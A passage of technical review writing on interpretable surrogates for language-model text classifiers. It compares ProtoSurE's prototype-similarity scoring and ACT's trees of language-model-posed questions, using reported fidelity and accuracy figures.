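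Whole sentences are easier to interpret. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) describes ProtoSurE, a surrogate that compares each sentence in a document with 10 to 100 learned prototypes. Each prototype is a vector, shown to the reader as the training sentence closest to it. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the similarities, with learned weights.

In their example, one sentence in a hotel review has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. The prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about service and breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. A reader can check each comparison without knowing anything about embeddings.

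Wei and colleagues report an average fidelity of 89.58% over four language models and four text datasets. They call it "accuracy", but they measure it against the language models' predictions. This is close to J-Miner's 88.8%, but the tasks and source models differ, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. For one Llama model, fidelity reached 99.1% on hotel reviews and 86.3% on consumer complaints.

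ProtoSurE has a separate text encoder, guided by scores for each word's importance to the source model. As with ProtoTree, its similarity scores may differ from a reader's judgement. Adding up sentences also makes it harder to represent meaning that spans them, as in "I expected a masterpiece. It wasn't."

*ACT* keeps the tree but has a language model answer a plain-language question at each node. Each node starts with a question about whether the document belongs to the positive class, without saying what that class is. The language model then compares up to 50 correctly sorted documents with up to 50 wrongly sorted ones on each side of the split, describes how they differ, and proposes a better question. After up to 20 rounds, ACT keeps the question with the lowest Gini impurity.

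The trees have two to four levels. On IMDB, three-level ACT trees averaged 95.1% accuracy across four language models, compared with 66.8% for a three-level tree built on word scores. On descriptions of tuberculosis symptoms, however, four-level ACT trees averaged 72.8%, below the word tree's 78.8%. Their accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 82.3% depending on the language model.

These are accuracies on gold labels, and ACT replaces the classifier instead of explaining it. A single readable question can also leave much of the difficult judgement to ACT's language model. On IMDB, the same models scored 94.1% when asked directly for the sentiment.

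A developer could turn ACT into a surrogate by growing the tree on the source classifier's predictions and measuring how often the two agree on new documents. The tree would need a language-model call for every question on a document's path, but a moderator could answer the same questions without a model. Comparing the moderator's path with the tree's would show whether people interpret each question as the language model does.
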